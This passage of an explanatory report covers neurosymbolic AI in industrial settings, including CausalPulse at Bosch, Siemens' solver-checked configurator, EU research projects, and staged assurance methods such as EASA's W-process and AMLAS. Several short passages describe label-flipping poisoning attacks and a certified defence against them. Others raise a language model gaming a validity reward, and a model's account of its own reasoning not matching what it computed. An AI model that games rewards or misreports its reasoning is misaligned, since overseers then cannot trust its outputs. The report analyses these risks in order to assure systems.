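Modern pretrained models can also tolerate bad labels. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, a 2026 paper, tests TabPFN, a network that its developers trained in advance to make predictions from tables. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that flipping up to 35% of the labels in a two-class task did not reduce its ability to rank one class above the other. TabPFN had no rules for the task. (The flips were random, so most labels were still correct.)

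Deliberate attacks on labels are harder to resist, but there is a statistical defence against those too. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) tests it on 13,007 images of 1s and 7s. An attack that flipped 500 labels, less than 4% of the total, cut an undefended classifier's accuracy to 47%, while the defence guaranteed 75% without any rules about digits. With only one label flipped, however, the defence guaranteed just 94%, while the undefended classifier still scored 99%.

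According to the 2020 abstract on event recognition, rules take work to maintain, are limited by what the logic can express, and make training and operation slow. In the 2023 tests, a system that used a neural network to imitate the rules trained 15 to 25 times as fast as the one with explicit logic.

The sceptic's case looks strong for random labelling errors and average accuracy. But none of these experiments compares a current foundation model (a large model pretrained for many uses) with a neurosymbolic system on industrial data, so they can't show whether the sceptic is right about industrial plants. The Siemens engineers' experience with language models as configurators is closer to such a comparison, but they published no figures.

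### Rare faults and hard limits

Advocates of rules can reply that a plant with two leaks a year can't simply collect more data. A manufacturer could pool records of 1,000 leaks a year from 500 such plants, but the plants would differ in their pipes, sensors and loads.

Rules do not always make up for scarce data. With a twentieth of the photographs, the version with rules reached 30.1% accuracy and the neural one 41.1%. Richards and colleagues conclude that rules save data mainly when the task involves a known logical operation and some classes are much rarer than others. A mass-balance calculation for detecting leaks seems to meet both conditions, but a rule that a leak "looks like" a certain vibration pattern probably does not.

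Rules also help when the requirement changes. Roig Vilamala and colleagues trained their event system to 97.5% accuracy, then replaced its event definitions with quite different ones. It scored 96.3% on the new events without retraining, because the network still only had to read digits.

The strongest reply to the sceptic concerns limits that the equipment must never exceed. A learned controller that sets a valve once a second and respects its limit 99.99% of the time will still break the limit about nine times a day. A simple check on the output can prevent all of these violations, but high average accuracy cannot guarantee this. However, this argument only supports putting a check around the network, and it applies equally to a foundation model. A company could therefore accept the sceptic's view of how to recognise faults and still write the valve limit by hand.

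### From a benchmark to a running plant

Benchmarks test rules under unusually favourable conditions. The rule for adding five digits is always correct, whereas the plant's shutdown rule doesn't cover the blocked valve. Laboratory tests can show how well a system uses a correct rule, but not whether engineers have written the right rules for their plant.

The disturbances also differ. Random noise affects each reading separately and tends to average out over a minute. A partly blocked pressure line can shift all of a sensor's readings in the same direction for weeks, and moving from half load to full load changes the readings of all sensors at once. An attacker with access to the pressure sensor can send any value, however far it is from the true one.

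High accuracy on a benchmark can also mean many errors a day in a control room. The best counting system was right 98.5% of the time. At that accuracy, a monitor making 86,400 decisions a day would be wrong about 1,300 times, and nearly all of these errors would be false alarms.

Richards and colleagues acknowledge that they used mostly academic datasets and call for comparisons between well-engineered systems in the real world. The plant's owner could get closer to such a comparison by replaying a year of recorded readings through both versions of the monitor. This would not work for the learned pump controller, because recorded temperatures cannot change in response to its commands.

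## Reports from industrial use

Reports from working plants could show whether a neurosymbolic system helps engineers find faults sooner or scrap fewer parts, which benchmarks don't measure. But most published reports describe systems that companies are still building or installing, and their figures often measure other things.

### Finding the cause of a bad grind

A Bosch plant in South Carolina makes oxygen sensors and grinds each sensor element in 12 steps, on a line with 18 robotic stations. About 4% of the output is scrap, which costs roughly $15 million a year. When a measured distance or angle falls outside its tolerance, engineers need to know which setting caused it. *CausalPulse* (Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes the likely causes. The team, from two US universities and Bosch's AI research centre, described the system in March 2026 as "being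 deployed" at the plant.

The system builds a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. For the Bosch data, it learns the arrows with greedy equivalence search, an algorithm that adds and removes arrows as long as this improves the graph's fit to the data. The data alone often don't determine an arrow's direction. For example, if the grinding depth at step 4 and the angle measured after step 4 rise and fall together, a graph in which depth affects angle may fit as well as one in which angle affects depth.

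Experts at the plant know which directions are possible. They label each variable as a setting or a measurement and record the step it belongs to. A setting may affect measurements at the same step or a later one, and a measurement may affect only later measurements. The rules forbid all other arrows. With one setting and one measurement at each of the 12 steps, the rules would allow 144 of the 552 possible arrows.

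The software enforces these rules strictly, so the algorithm can't propose a forbidden arrow, however strong the evidence for it. This prevents absurd diagnoses, such as a setting at step 9 causing a defect at step 4, but the system also can't recover from a wrong rule. For example, the line sometimes repeats a grind after an anomaly. If an operator changes the angle for the repeat because of a bad measurement, the measurement has affected a setting, but the rules forbid that arrow.

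Once the graph is complete, another program follows the arrows back from the bad measurement and ranks the possible causes. It scores each cause by combining how plausible the path to it is in the graph with how unusual the values along that path were.

An engineer types a question, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, plans which tools to use to answer it, such as data cleaning, anomaly detection, graph learning and cause ranking. After each tool runs, the model reviews the results and can change the remaining steps, for instance by dropping the search for causes if the detector finds nothing abnormal. The model does not choose the causes itself. The language model is apparently the only neural network used on the Bosch data, because the neural anomaly detector works on images combined with sensor readings over time.

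### Completed workflows and correct causes

Shyalika and colleagues report success rates of 98.73% on the Bosch data and 98.0% on data from a prototype rocket assembly line at the University of South Carolina. These rates measure whether the system completed its workflow correctly, not whether its diagnosis was correct, so a successful run could still identify the wrong setting as the cause. The researchers wrote down the steps that each type of question should trigger, then checked whether the system planned those steps, called the right tools, reused earlier results where possible and passed information between its components. In their table, 8 of 550 checks failed on the Bosch data and 11 of 550 on the rocket data. The Bosch count gives 98.55%, slightly less than the published figure.

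The paper also measures how often the system named a correct cause, but only for the Bosch data:

| Part of the ranked list | Anomalies with at least one correct cause |
|---|---|
| first cause | 44% |
| first two causes | 65% |
| first three causes | 73% |

Longer lists did not raise the last figure, so for 27% of anomalies the system listed no correct cause. On average, 46% of the causes it listed were correct, and it found 40% of the true ones. In one case, the true causes were the angle and depth at step 3 and the depth at step 4. The system listed the angle at step 4 first and the depth at step 4 second, which counts as a success within the first two.

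The definition of "true cause" is also weak. The researchers inspected each anomaly and marked the variables that changed at that moment, but a change can be harmless and the defect can have an earlier cause. By this definition, a program that listed whatever had just changed would score close to 100%. A better test would be to correct the setting that the system identifies as the cause and see whether the defect disappears, but the paper reports no such test.

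It also doesn't compare the system with an engineer working alone, or with the same algorithm without the rules. Shyalika and colleagues say the rules reduce spurious correlations, which is plausible, but they give no figures to support this. Their table comparing the system with four other industrial assistants covers features but not results.

On a laptop, the Bosch analysis took about 53 seconds and the rocket analysis about 60, each with roughly a million samples but only five variables. The run time grew approximately linearly with the number of variables. If it were proportional, analysing all 26 measured variables in the Bosch data would take about four and a half minutes. The published totals equal the sum of the times for the four stages, so they probably leave out the time the language model spends planning. Even several minutes would be fast enough for an engineer looking for a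 cause, but far too slow for an automatic shutdown.

### Product configuration at Siemens

Siemens uses a similar idea to restrict what a language model can write. In the configuration system that Valerio and colleagues described in September 2026, a language model turns a customer's written request into a product specification. The symbolic part, a knowledge base and a constraint solver, intervenes at two points in the most mature version.

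As the model generates text, a filter removes any next word or word piece that would create an unknown feature or an illegal value. For example, a motor might come only in 230 and 400 volts. If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to 380 volts, 0.3 to 400 and 0.2 to 230, the filter removes 380 and rescales the others to 0.6 for 400 and 0.4 for 230.

After each element is completed, the solver works out how the choice affects the rest of the product. For example, choosing an electric motor may require specifying a voltage and a torque. Looking ahead matters because a series of legal choices can lead to a dead end, such as a motor and a gearbox that both fit the frame but not each other.

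In the resulting product, a formal solver checks the language model's output as the model writes it. According to Valerio and colleagues, the solver guarantees that every configuration contains no invented features and satisfies all the constraints. This is the company's claim about its own system, and the guarantee depends on the knowledge base being correct. If the knowledge base still lists a discontinued motor as available, the solver will approve it.

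The team also describes using the solver only in training, to reward the language model for valid configurations. The finished system is faster because it doesn't have to run the solver, but its output is only likely to be valid, not guaranteed. A model rewarded for validity alone might learn to offer every customer the same few valid products, so the team adds a reward for meeting the customer's requirements. A second language model assesses whether those requirements are met, so there is no formal check on that part.

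The team is still running preliminary experiments on industrial product models to study reliability, speed, explainability and the effort involved. They have not published error rates for the neurosymbolic version or a comparison with Siemens's existing symbolic configurators. They warn that researchers have tested most neurosymbolic methods on small academic problems, while an industrial configurator can involve millions of variables and constraints.

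### Robots, workers and water pipes

The EU's ULTIMATE project, which funded the work on satellite fault detection, also studied people and robots working together in logistics. Its demonstrator detects workers and tracks their positions precisely. In such a system, a neural network would typically locate people and rules would decide when a robot must slow down or stop. The CORDIS entry, *mUlti-Level Trustworthiness to IMprove the Adoption of hybrid arTificial intelligencE*, lists two papers on explainable neurosymbolic reasoning for this purpose, one with "real-world application" in its title. The entry gives no figures for accuracy, stoppages or accidents.

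According to the AI4Europe website, ULTIMATE will reduce downtime by 30%. The website gives no baseline for this figure, which is the project's forecast and not evidence that any plant had less downtime.

Tracking also puts workers' privacy at risk, because a manager can use a record of where they stand to see who takes long breaks. Under the project's ethics requirements, an adviser had to protect workers' privacy and make sure that they were truly free to refuse to take part in the research. Workers may find it harder to refuse tracking once a company installs such a system permanently.

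A second EU project, EVENFLOW, tried to forecast problems. It ran from October 2022 to September 2025, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *EVENFLOW* page. Neural networks turned streams of sensor data into simple events, and a symbolic part looked for patterns in those events over time. For example, if a robot brakes twice within ten seconds while another robot enters the same aisle, the system might predict a collision.

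The EVENFLOW project's two industrial uses were factory robots and water pipes. *EVENFLOW Use Cases* (AI-on-Demand Platform, 2023) explains that transport robots sometimes stall or hit obstacles because they perceive only part of their surroundings. It also describes a plan to predict pipe malfunctions from sensors that measure cracks, leaks, temperature, pressure and flow. This is close to the plant monitor's task, except that the operator would get a warning in time to schedule a repair.

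CORDIS's *Robust Learning and Reasoning for Complex Event Forecasting*, a report on the project's work up to March 2024, says that the data for both uses came from simulations. A simulated leak follows equations the developers chose, so success on such data doesn't show that the system can forecast a kind of leak they didn't anticipate. The project's deliverables listed on CORDIS include a final evaluation of the tools in all its use cases, but its public summaries give no figures for how many collisions or leaks the system forecast, how early it forecast them, or how many false alarms it raised.

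### A proposal for regulated processes

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, June 2026) sets out a research agenda for companies that must follow fixed procedures, such as drug manufacturers. It does not report results from a working system.

When a contaminated raw material arrives at a drug factory, the company has to classify the problem, contain it, find the cause, correct it and record every step. Someone other than the investigator must approve the correction. In the proposed design, a formal model of the procedure determines which steps are possible at each point, and a language model does the reading and writing within each step. To classify the contamination, for instance, the language model reads the incident description and may answer only "minor", "major" or "critical". The software checks that a critical case triggers the compulsory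 notice to the regulator before the process can continue.

Rombach and colleagues call this "compliance-by-construction" because nobody can skip an approval or carry out the steps in the wrong order. But the design doesn't make the language model's judgements correct. If the model calls a critical contamination "minor", its answer still has the right form, and the rule about notifying the regulator never applies. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge this and want additional checks on the content. They also say that the most useful requirement, that a correction must address the root cause, is hard to verify formally.

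Ordinary workflow software has enforced the order of steps for decades. Rombach and colleagues argue that the proposal is still needed because such software assumes that a trusted person or a predictable script carries out each step, and a language model is neither. This is a good reason for extra checks on the model's answers, but the part of the design with a firm guarantee, enforcing the order of steps, is one that existing software already handles well.

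They acknowledge that the feasibility of their approach "remains to be demonstrated". They also argue that it is urgent because the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, a date that lawmakers have since postponed.

### What operators see and can change

CausalPulse shows an engineer a learned causal graph and a ranked list of paths from possible causes to the defect. Experts on the factory floor can inspect and correct the graph. The system also uses fixed rules to suggest what to examine next, and the engineer can confirm the suggestion or let the planner carry it out automatically. Engineers have much more control than they would with an unexplained alarm, but they can also introduce errors. If an engineer deletes a correct arrow from the graph, the system may be unable to find that cause again.

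EVENFLOW produced a tool that lets users add rules to a forecasting model and trace the logic behind a forecast. The AI-on-Demand Platform's *Reasoning-Based Forecast Interpreter* (2026) recommends the tool to data scientists, researchers, business analysts and compliance officers, but not to machine operators. The page says the tool promotes trust but reports no test with users.

Rombach and colleagues propose varying the amount of human control with the risk and the model's uncertainty. A language model could draft a routine summary on its own, while a person would have to confirm a classification that triggers a report to the authorities. Conformal methods could help decide when to involve a person. If both "minor" and "major" remain possible at the required confidence, the software would pass the case to a person.

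They also want explanations to show which parts a reader can rely on. The record of the steps the process followed is accurate by design, but a language model's account of its own reasoning may not match what it computed.

None of these reports measures whether people make better decisions with the system than without it. That is a serious omission. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites Vaccaro and others' analysis of 370 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

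Even a competent person can make a system's diagnoses less accurate by overriding it. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 faults, and an engineer alone would get 80 right. She overrides the system 20 times, correcting 6 of its mistakes but replacing 14 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Together they get 82 right, more than the engineer alone but fewer than the system alone.

The analysis found that losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones, and more likely when the AI outperformed the person. Diagnosing a fault is a decision task, but CausalPulse's first answer was correct in only 44% of cases, so it may well be less accurate than an experienced engineer. If so, working together would be less likely to cause a loss. Nobody has published how often Bosch's engineers find the cause unaided.

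Scaraggi and colleagues argue that symbols could reduce these losses by giving people and machines a shared vocabulary. They also say researchers have done little work on neurosymbolic systems designed for collaboration. Bosch could test the idea on its line by letting engineers use the system for a random half of the anomalies. If engineers found the true cause within an hour in 60% of cases without it and 75% with it, about 150 anomalies in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

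### The cost of writing rules

Shyalika and colleagues write that before CausalPulse can work on a new production line, experts must provide the layout and order of the process, a description and type for every variable, and a small number of rules. They don't say how many hours this takes. The work should be manageable because the rules refer to types and step numbers rather than individual variables. If Bosch added a 13th grinding step, someone would have to label its variables but not write new rules.

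However, the labels have to be right. If someone labelled a measurement as a setting, the system could never propose a cause for a defect in that measurement, because the rules don't allow arrows that point to settings.

Rules about individual products probably take more work, since every new motor may bring new restrictions on the parts that fit it. Siemens already does this work because its conventional configurators need the same knowledge base, so the language model mostly adds software and computing costs. But if Siemens trained the rules into the model to save time in operation, it might have to retrain the model whenever a rule changed. Valerio and colleagues consider it an open question which knowledge should stay explicit and which can safely become part of the model.

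Drug manufacturers also have much of the material already, in procedures they maintain and audit. But most regulations are in ordinary language, and somebody has to turn them into statements that software can enforce. Rombach and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft these statements and symbolic tools could check them for contradictions. An expert would still have to review the drafts, as with any specification that a language model writes. They also concede that the extra complexity may not be worthwhile for low-risk processes.

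None of these reports gives a figure for the cost of writing or maintaining rules. A company choosing between a rule-based design and a purely learned one therefore has to estimate that cost itself to compare it with the cost of collecting and labelling data.

### Missing comparisons and failures

The developers of each system also wrote or supplied most of the public information about it. Their figures may still be accurate, and Shyalika and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the 44% result alongside the 98% ones. But project summaries can overstate the research. The EVENFLOW report on CORDIS says that verifying the robustness of systems that combine neural learning with logical reasoning "was not possible" before the project, while EVENFLOW researchers Manginas and colleagues make a narrower claim and discuss three earlier approaches.

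Unsuccessful projects are also missing from these reports. A company that tries a neurosymbolic system and then removes it has little reason to publish what went wrong, so the success rate of such projects cannot be estimated from published cases. Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues observe that researchers have seldom applied neurosymbolic AI to safety-critical systems. In their own preliminary tests, they found that recognising violations of safety rules in sequences of sensor data can be extremely difficult.

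None of the reports shows that a system reduced scrap, downtime or accidents. Scrap would be the easiest to measure. If CausalPulse lowered the Bosch plant's scrap rate from 4% to 3%, the plant would save roughly $3.75 million a year, which should be visible in its accounts. Bosch could use the system in alternate weeks to separate its effect from those of changes in materials or staff.

Accidents are too rare for such a comparison. A factory could instead count sudden stops and near misses, which happen more often. However, a robot that stopped whenever a person was in sight would have very few near misses and would deliver almost nothing.

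## Staged development and the evidence collected at each stage

Accidents are too rare for a factory to learn from them quickly whether a new monitor works, but the factory can limit the harm the monitor could do while gathering evidence. Engineers usually do this in stages. They first test the system where a mistake does no harm, then connect it to real equipment without letting it act, and then let it make decisions while other safeguards stay in place. At each stage, they require specific evidence before giving the system more authority. This order also saves money, because a badly worded rule that takes an afternoon to correct on paper could take months to correct in 500 plants.

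In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, similarly recommends matching the effort spent on assurance to both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. A tool may need no qualification if somebody always checks its output independently.

### Three stages in the ULTIMATE project

The ULTIMATE project, which funded the work on satellite fault detection, planned its research in three stages. According to Łukasiewicz-PIAP's *ULTIMATE Project*, the project ran from October 2022 to September 2025 with a budget of about €3.5 million. Thales led it with seven partners, including a robot manufacturer and France's national metrology laboratory.

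CORDIS's *Trustworthy AI for industries* sets out the aims of the three stages. The right-hand column below lists outputs that CORDIS and the AI4Europe website have published.

| Stage | Aim | Public outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build hybrid algorithms from varied data and physical constraints | Algorithms for satellite faults, for safety where people and robots share a space, and for coordinating robots that sort and carry objects |
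| 2 | Explain, evaluate and validate the algorithms, and check legal and ethical compliance | A template for trustworthiness requirements, papers on measuring the quality of explanations, code for explaining object detectors, and the satellite proofs |
| 3 | Try the algorithms in robotics and space | A dataset in which two robots help three people assemble electronic devices, and papers on the robotics and satellite uses |

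CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* covers the project's progress up to March 2024. It claims "significant strides" in implementing the algorithms in industrial environments and assessing their performance, but also says that the first versions were "not yet evaluated". The project had chosen performance indicators for each use, but the report gives no target values or scores.

The public results from the remaining 18 months are mostly separate papers. CORDIS also lists an assessment report that covers software and hardware testing, a statistical estimate of the AI component's impact, verification of control components, and ethics. The project's public summaries do not report whether the finished algorithms met their targets or whether downtime fell as forecast. ULTIMATE delivered methods, tools and some well-documented component results, but its published evidence is weakest for the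 third stage, which matters most to a factory.

ULTIMATE's stages were also kinds of work, not gates. The public plan gives no score that an algorithm had to reach before its trial in robotics or space. The project did collect requirements, and *Ensuring Trustworthiness of Hybrid AI-Based Robotics Systems*, by Eguia, Quintano and colleagues, describes how. Even so, the designers of the satellite detector did not plan for formal verification, and Longuet and colleagues could later prove properties only of its two networks. A gate at the start that required the designers to state what they would need to prove might have led to simpler data processing.

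In February 2025, ULTIMATE and three related EU projects published a joint statement, *Trustworthy AI Cluster* (2025). They argued that work on trustworthiness must cover a system's whole life, and proposed questionnaires in which customers, developers and testers consider ethics alongside technical criteria. They listed transferring such frameworks between industries as a future challenge.

### The W-shaped process in aviation

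Aviation has a more formal process. Engineers traditionally picture development as a V. On the way down, they divide the requirements for an aircraft into requirements for its systems and then for individual programs, then write the code. On the way up, they test the code, the systems and the aircraft, each against the requirements for its level.

This depends on tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for a network's weights. Engineers also usually measure how much of a program their tests have executed. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore score 100%, which makes the measure useless.

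EASA's solution is to add a second V for learning, which turns the diagram into a W. In outline, the work goes as follows:

1. Engineers assess what would happen if the function failed and assign it a development assurance level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).
2. They write requirements for the learned part and define its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it has to work.
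3. They collect data, check its quality, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
4. They train the model and record the data, settings and software that produced it.
5. They test the model on independent data, check its robustness, and estimate how much worse it could perform on new inputs. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. They convert the model into software and hardware for the aircraft and check that its behaviour has not changed.
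7. They install it in the larger system and test that system against the original requirements.

The conversion is easy to overlook. Suppose the plant monitor reports a leak whenever its score is above zero, and readings from a leak score 0.02 on the developer's workstation. If the plant's computer rounds the weights to fewer digits, the score might become −0.01, and the monitor would miss the leak, an error that tests on the workstation would not reveal.

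The process specifies what developers must show but largely leaves open how they show it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines identify which tools and methods achieve EASA's objectives.

### AMLAS and the assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It includes the reasons why the system's tests are sufficient, which test results alone do not provide. For the plant monitor, the main claim might be "the monitor is acceptable for stopping this plant at loads between 40% and 100%". Supporting claims would cover the rule, the network, the sensors and the shutdown valve, each with its own evidence.

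AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for writing the part of this argument that concerns a learned component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a piece of the argument.

The team begins with scoping, which defines the component's role and the safety requirements the wider system places on it. It then turns these safety requirements into testable requirements for a model. For example, "shut down when coolant escapes" might become "detect 99% of leaks above 0.5 litres a second at every load, despite sensor errors of up to 0.5 °C".

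In the data stage, the team argues that its data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keeps some of it away from the people who train the model. During model learning, the team records why it chose this model and these settings. In the verification stage, it tests the model on the data kept back, and can add formal proofs. In deployment, the last stage, it integrates the model and checks that the assumptions made in scoping hold in the real system. If the evidence at any stage is too weak, the team goes back to an earlier one.

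### ED-324/ARP6983 in late 2026

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE International (US) has been working since 2019 on a standard that both European and US regulators could accept. The standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, drew on AMLAS, among other methods, and also follows a W-shaped development process.

The basic unit in SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is the "machine learning constituent", defined as one or more models and the data processing they need, treated as a single entity for assurance. Engineers write requirements and an architecture for the constituent, manage the data, design and train the model, validate the requirements, and verify the results. They then apply existing standards to the software and hardware. The trained model's performance must be preserved through that step, and Bezzecchi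 and colleagues explain that engineers can confirm this only after integrating the parts.

The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and don't change afterwards. It stops at level C, the middle of the five levels, and leaves out information security and human factors. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. As of October 2026 the document is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked uses are due in June 2027.

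The binding European rules are not ready. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the comment period closed in March and the comments were still unanswered in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose it as a trial because the pilot always makes the decision, so the network was placed at level D. The company documented the network's design, operating conditions, data, training and test results, and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The industry as a whole is therefore introducing learned components in stages,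 starting with harmless functions.

### Rules, networks and the interface between them

These methods say far more about networks than about rules.

| Method | Learned part | Symbolic part | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's W | Data quality, independent tests, robustness, limits on performance with new inputs | Existing software standards for traceable code, with guidance on reasoning systems still in draft | Defined operating conditions, and a check after conversion |
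| AMLAS | Testable safety requirements, justified data, recorded training choices, verification | Left to the safety case for the wider system | Scoping before training, integration tests afterwards |
| ED-324 draft | Supervised learning, no changes in service, up to level C | Existing software standards | Model and data processing treated as one entity |

The plant monitor's rule is ordinary code that an engineer can trace to a requirement, but larger symbolic components may not be. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest guidance, explains that the agency distinguishes hand-written rules from systems in which a reasoning engine derives conclusions from a knowledge base. For the second kind, assurance concentrates on whether the knowledge is correct and complete. A configurator with hundreds of features and rules could well be a system of this kind.

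That guidance is only a proposal, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the draft rules of November 2025 cover only data-driven systems, with knowledge-based and hybrid ones to follow. A company that builds a neurosymbolic system today therefore has to design much of the assurance for the interface. It should at least write down what each concept means and test the concepts separately, because a network with a reasoning shortcut could otherwise pass every test of its final decisions.

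### The plant monitor at five gates

The gates below are an invented example of how the plant's owner could combine these methods.

**Specification.** Before anyone trains a network, the team defines a leak as a loss of more than 0.5 litres a second, lists the loads and temperatures at which the monitor has to work, and states how fast the shutdown command must follow. It analyses the hazards, including the blocked valve that no rule covers, and confirms that "shutdown" leaves the coolant pump running. It also decides which properties to prove later, so that programmers can keep the data processing simple enough for a verifier. The evidence is a hazard analysis and a specification that the process engineers, operators and maintenance crew have reviewed. If they can't agree on what counts as a leak, the team should stop, because the network would learn from inconsistent labels.

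**Component tests and proofs.** The team checks the rule with a truth table, stages leaks and overheating separately on a test rig, and proves that sensor errors of up to 0.5 °C cannot change the decision for the recorded readings. It then repeats the tests on the plant's computer. Results for each load matter more than the average. If the monitor detects 99% of 900 leaks staged at half load but only 70% of 100 staged at full load, its overall detection rate is 96.1%. That would meet a 95% target set only for the average, but the full-load result is a clear reason to stop.

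**Simulation.** Parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. For example, a programmer might try to reduce false alarms by requiring three leak reports in a row before a shutdown. The network reports once a second, so the shutdown command comes two seconds after the first report, but the specification allows only one. A simulated plant can expose this, along with the effects of broken cables, stuck valves and sudden changes of load. The evidence is a record of every scenario and a comparison showing that the simulator reproduces real recordings. If the simulator doesn't reproduce them, or if the monitor misses a deadline, the system should not move on to the real plant.

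**Operation without authority.** The monitor now reads live data and records its decisions, while the existing protection runs the plant. Operators shouldn't see its output, since they might act on it and spoil the comparison. This stage measures false alarms well. If the owner tolerates four a year, nine months without one would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. It provides much less evidence about missed leaks. With two leaks a year, a three-month trial has a 61% chance of containing none, so the evidence on detection still comes mainly from the test rig. The team should stop if the monitor misses a real leak, or if the plant keeps running in conditions outside the specification.

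**Limited authority with monitoring.** In the final stage, the monitor may stop the plant, but it cannot block a shutdown by the separate pressure switch. If the monitor misses a leak, the plant is still at least as well protected as before, provided that nobody has relaxed other precautions because of the monitor. Software checks for drifting sensors and unfamiliar readings, and the team reviews every shutdown. The team also decides in advance when the monitor will lose its authority, for instance after one missed leak or two false shutdowns in a month. Without a limit set in advance, a manager under pressure to keep production going can explain away each failure.

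### Repeating the evidence after a change

Evidence applies to the version of the system it was collected from. EASA's guidance requires an impact analysis even when only the computer or the software environment changes, and earlier approval does not carry over automatically. For the plant monitor, the two most common changes require different work.

| Gate | After a change to a rule | After retraining the network |
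|---|---|---|
| Specification | Repeat the affected hazard analysis and look for conflicts with other rules | Confirm that the concepts and operating range still apply |
| Component tests and proofs | Repeat the truth table and every proof that includes the rule | Repeat all tests and proofs that include the network |
| Simulation | Run all scenarios again | Run all scenarios again |
| Operation without authority | Replay the network's recorded reports through the new rule, and add a live trial if the rule needs a new concept | Replay the raw readings, then hold a new live trial |
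| Limited authority | Start a new period of close review | Withdraw authority until the earlier gates are complete, then start a new period |

Changing a rule usually takes less work than changing the network. Software can run a year of the network's past outputs through the new rule in minutes, and the tests of the network remain valid.

The exception is a new rule that depends on a distinction the old one didn't need, such as a rule that requires different responses to leaks and overheating. A reasoning shortcut that was harmless under the old rule can then become dangerous, so the team has to test again whether the network can tell the two faults apart.

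### Good paperwork for an unsafe system

Critics of this approach fear that it is better at producing documents than at making systems safe. The worst known example is the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had misjudged the fire hazard that destroyed it.

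According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a related concern that the draft of ED-324 emphasises how developers work over evaluation of the system they deploy. The FAA would rather have evidence about the trained model: its precision, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, its behaviour inside and outside its operating conditions, and how fully the data cover those conditions.

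The committee replies that its approach is based on performance and limits the risk by excluding the two highest levels and any learning in service. Both sides have a point. Tests of the installed monitor are better evidence about it than minutes of a design review. But the tests can't cover a kind of leak that nobody thought to stage, and a record of how the team chose its data may reveal the omission. Process evidence is therefore a poor substitute for tests and is most useful for finding gaps in them.

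The Nimrod case also suggests giving someone outside the team the job of looking for reasons why the system is unsafe, and the power to stop it from moving to the next stage.

### Putting a number on confidence

It is difficult to sum up an assurance case in a single figure, such as "95% confident", though an owner might like one. Suppose the case depends on ten claims, all of which must be true, and the team is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Claims in a real case are rarely independent, since the same recordings may support several of them. The 95% given for each claim is also usually somebody's judgement rather than a measurement.

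Researchers have proposed many ways to do this calculation. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. They also found that proponents mostly offered illustrative examples instead of experiments. The sensible response is to drop the single figure. The false alarm rate comes from data and should be reported with a confidence level, but the claim that the hazard analysis is complete does not have one. The owner learns more from an assurance case that lists its weakest claims separately than from an average.

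### Systems that do not stay fixed

The evidence collected at each gate applies only if the system that passes is the one that will run. The FAA makes this explicit by distinguishing "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, and it will begin with learned AI. But the plant still changes as pumps wear, dirt collects in the pipes, and operators find new ways of running the equipment, so a fixed network can slowly become unsuited to it. The usual response is to monitor the readings and withdraw the network's authority when they leave the range in the specification.

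Retraining is harder to reconcile with gates. If the plant's owner retrains the network every three months, each version is replaced before it can finish its nine-month trial without authority. The owner can retrain less often, accept weaker evidence from replayed recordings, or freeze the network and adapt the rules where possible. Retraining less often seems safest for a monitor with a safety role. A company whose products or materials change every month may find the method impractical for its learned components.

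### Evidence that the processes find faults

There is some evidence from ordinary software, but it is not very encouraging. In 2003, Andy German of the defence company QinetiQ reported on an independent analysis of software for the C-130J transport aircraft, which suppliers had developed under the aviation standard DO-178B. The analysts still found errors, a small share of them relevant to safety, and found no difference between code developed to the standard's highest level and to the next one down. This suggests that a more demanding process does not automatically leave fewer errors. It doesn't show that the standard is useless, because the study had no comparison with code written without it.

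For learned components, the satellite detector is one case that supports staged development. It did very well in accuracy tests, and only the later robustness study found that it was sensitive to rescaling. However, this is a single system, with no second team that worked differently to compare it with.

The owner of the plant monitor could run a small experiment of this kind. An independent engineer would plant faults such as swapped labels, a wrong conversion factor or a filter that reacts too slowly in copies of the monitor, and count how many each gate catches. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault planted, but it would at least be evidence of whether the gates work.
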